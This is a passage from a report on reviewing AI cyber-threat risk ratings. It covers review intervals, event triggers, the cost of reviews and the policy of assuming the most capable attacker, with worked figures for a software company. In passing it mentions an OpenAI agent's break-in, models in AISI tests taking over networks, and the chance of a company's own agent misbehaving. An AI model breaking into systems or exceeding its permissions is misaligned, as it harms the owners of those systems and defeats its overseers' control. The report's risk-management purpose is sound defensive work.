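Published guidance differs on how often to review a risk assessment. NIST gives no interval. The EU's code of practice for AI developers calls for a review at least every 12 months, and sooner if there are doubts about the developer's framework, according to *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP. Anthropic reports every three to six months. *Why Vulnerability Management Must Move Beyond CVSS* (Ahmed, 2026) recommends that companies reassess vulnerabilities continuously.

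Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop didn't agree on how often to update a ranking either, but they generally agreed that changes in the evidence should prompt updates and that fixed dates alone aren't enough. A team that updates only on fixed dates may react too slowly when AI is changing quickly and waste effort when little has changed.

Event triggers work only if someone notices the event. OpenAI took almost 12 weeks to tell the Australian government about its agent's break-in, and a slow fall in cost may never make the news. Combining event triggers with scheduled reviews can shorten the delay. With a review every six months, a change waits 13 weeks on average before anyone considers it. If the team also notices three-quarters of changes within a week and catches the rest at the next review, the average wait is four weeks.

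Different parts of a rating also need to be reviewed at different intervals. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends occasional in-depth reviews for things that change slowly, such as a company's governance, and automated monitoring for things that change quickly, such as a system's configuration. The software company could monitor its agent's permissions automatically, review the assumed attackers every three months and review the size of each loss once a year. EPSS already provides a new forecast for known flaws every day.

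There is little evidence that frequent reviews prevent harm. Ahmed, who works for a security vendor, reports that in one case his company grouped thousands of findings into attack paths and so reduced the number needing attention by 70%. This doesn't show that more frequent reviews help. A team could collect better evidence by recording how long each re-rating took and whether it changed a decision. The team can try a longer interval between reviews if several in a row change nothing, and should shorten it if an incident exposes an outdated rating.

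At half an hour per threat, reviewing a ranking of 100 threats takes 50 hours. Doing that every month would take 600 hours a year, about a third of one person's working time. If only 20 of the ratings depend on skill, time, cost or the agent's ability, reviewing just those every month would take 120 hours a year.

Frequent changes can also disrupt the work the ranking is supposed to guide. Engineers may abandon a half-finished fix because another threat now ranks slightly higher, even though both estimates are guesses. One remedy is to record every new score but change the order of work only when a risk crosses a decision threshold or at least doubles.

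### Always assuming the most capable attacker

A team could avoid much of this work by always assuming the most capable attacker. It would then never underestimate an attacker's skill and rate a threat too low as a result, and it wouldn't need to track which criminals could use which model. This may well be an improvement for a small team that would otherwise not review its ratings at all.

The main objection is that many threats end up with the same rating. In Van hamme and colleagues' method, any threat with High impact scores either 6 or 9 against an attacker with High capability. Eight of the nine scenarios in their case study have High impact, so all eight would score 6 or 9 against such an attacker.

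Defenders of the policy could reply that the ties are useful because, once skill no longer separates the threats, the remaining factors are access, defences and the damage an attack could do, which are mostly within the company's control. The team can break ties by comparing the cost of each fix or by counting the routes that lead to the same harm. A finer scale would also help, since the software company's four threats all have different risks at the upper level.

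That answers the objection about ties, but the policy can still put the work in the wrong order. With only $12,000 to spend this year, the company could either buy the security keys or move the build server. Based on the upper-level figures, the policy would put the move first because it would prevent $45,000 in losses, compared with $36,000 for the keys. If attackers are still at today's level, the move would prevent only $1,800 in losses, while the keys would prevent $27,000.

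The policy doesn't completely prevent outdated ratings either. In April 2026, the best model in AISI's tests could take over a small, weakly defended network, and by December two models could take over a hardened one. A team that assumed "the most capable attacker" in April would still have needed to update its estimate of what that attacker could do. It would also have needed a separate estimate of how often its own agent might misbehave, because the assumption covers only outsiders.

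Jackson and colleagues suggest matching the assumption to the decision. Cautious, upper-end estimates are suited to deciding whether a risk has crossed a limit, but rougher ones can be enough for deciding what to fix first. The software company could therefore assume the most capable attacker when designing a new build server it will use for years, and use all three levels to decide what its engineers should work on this quarter.
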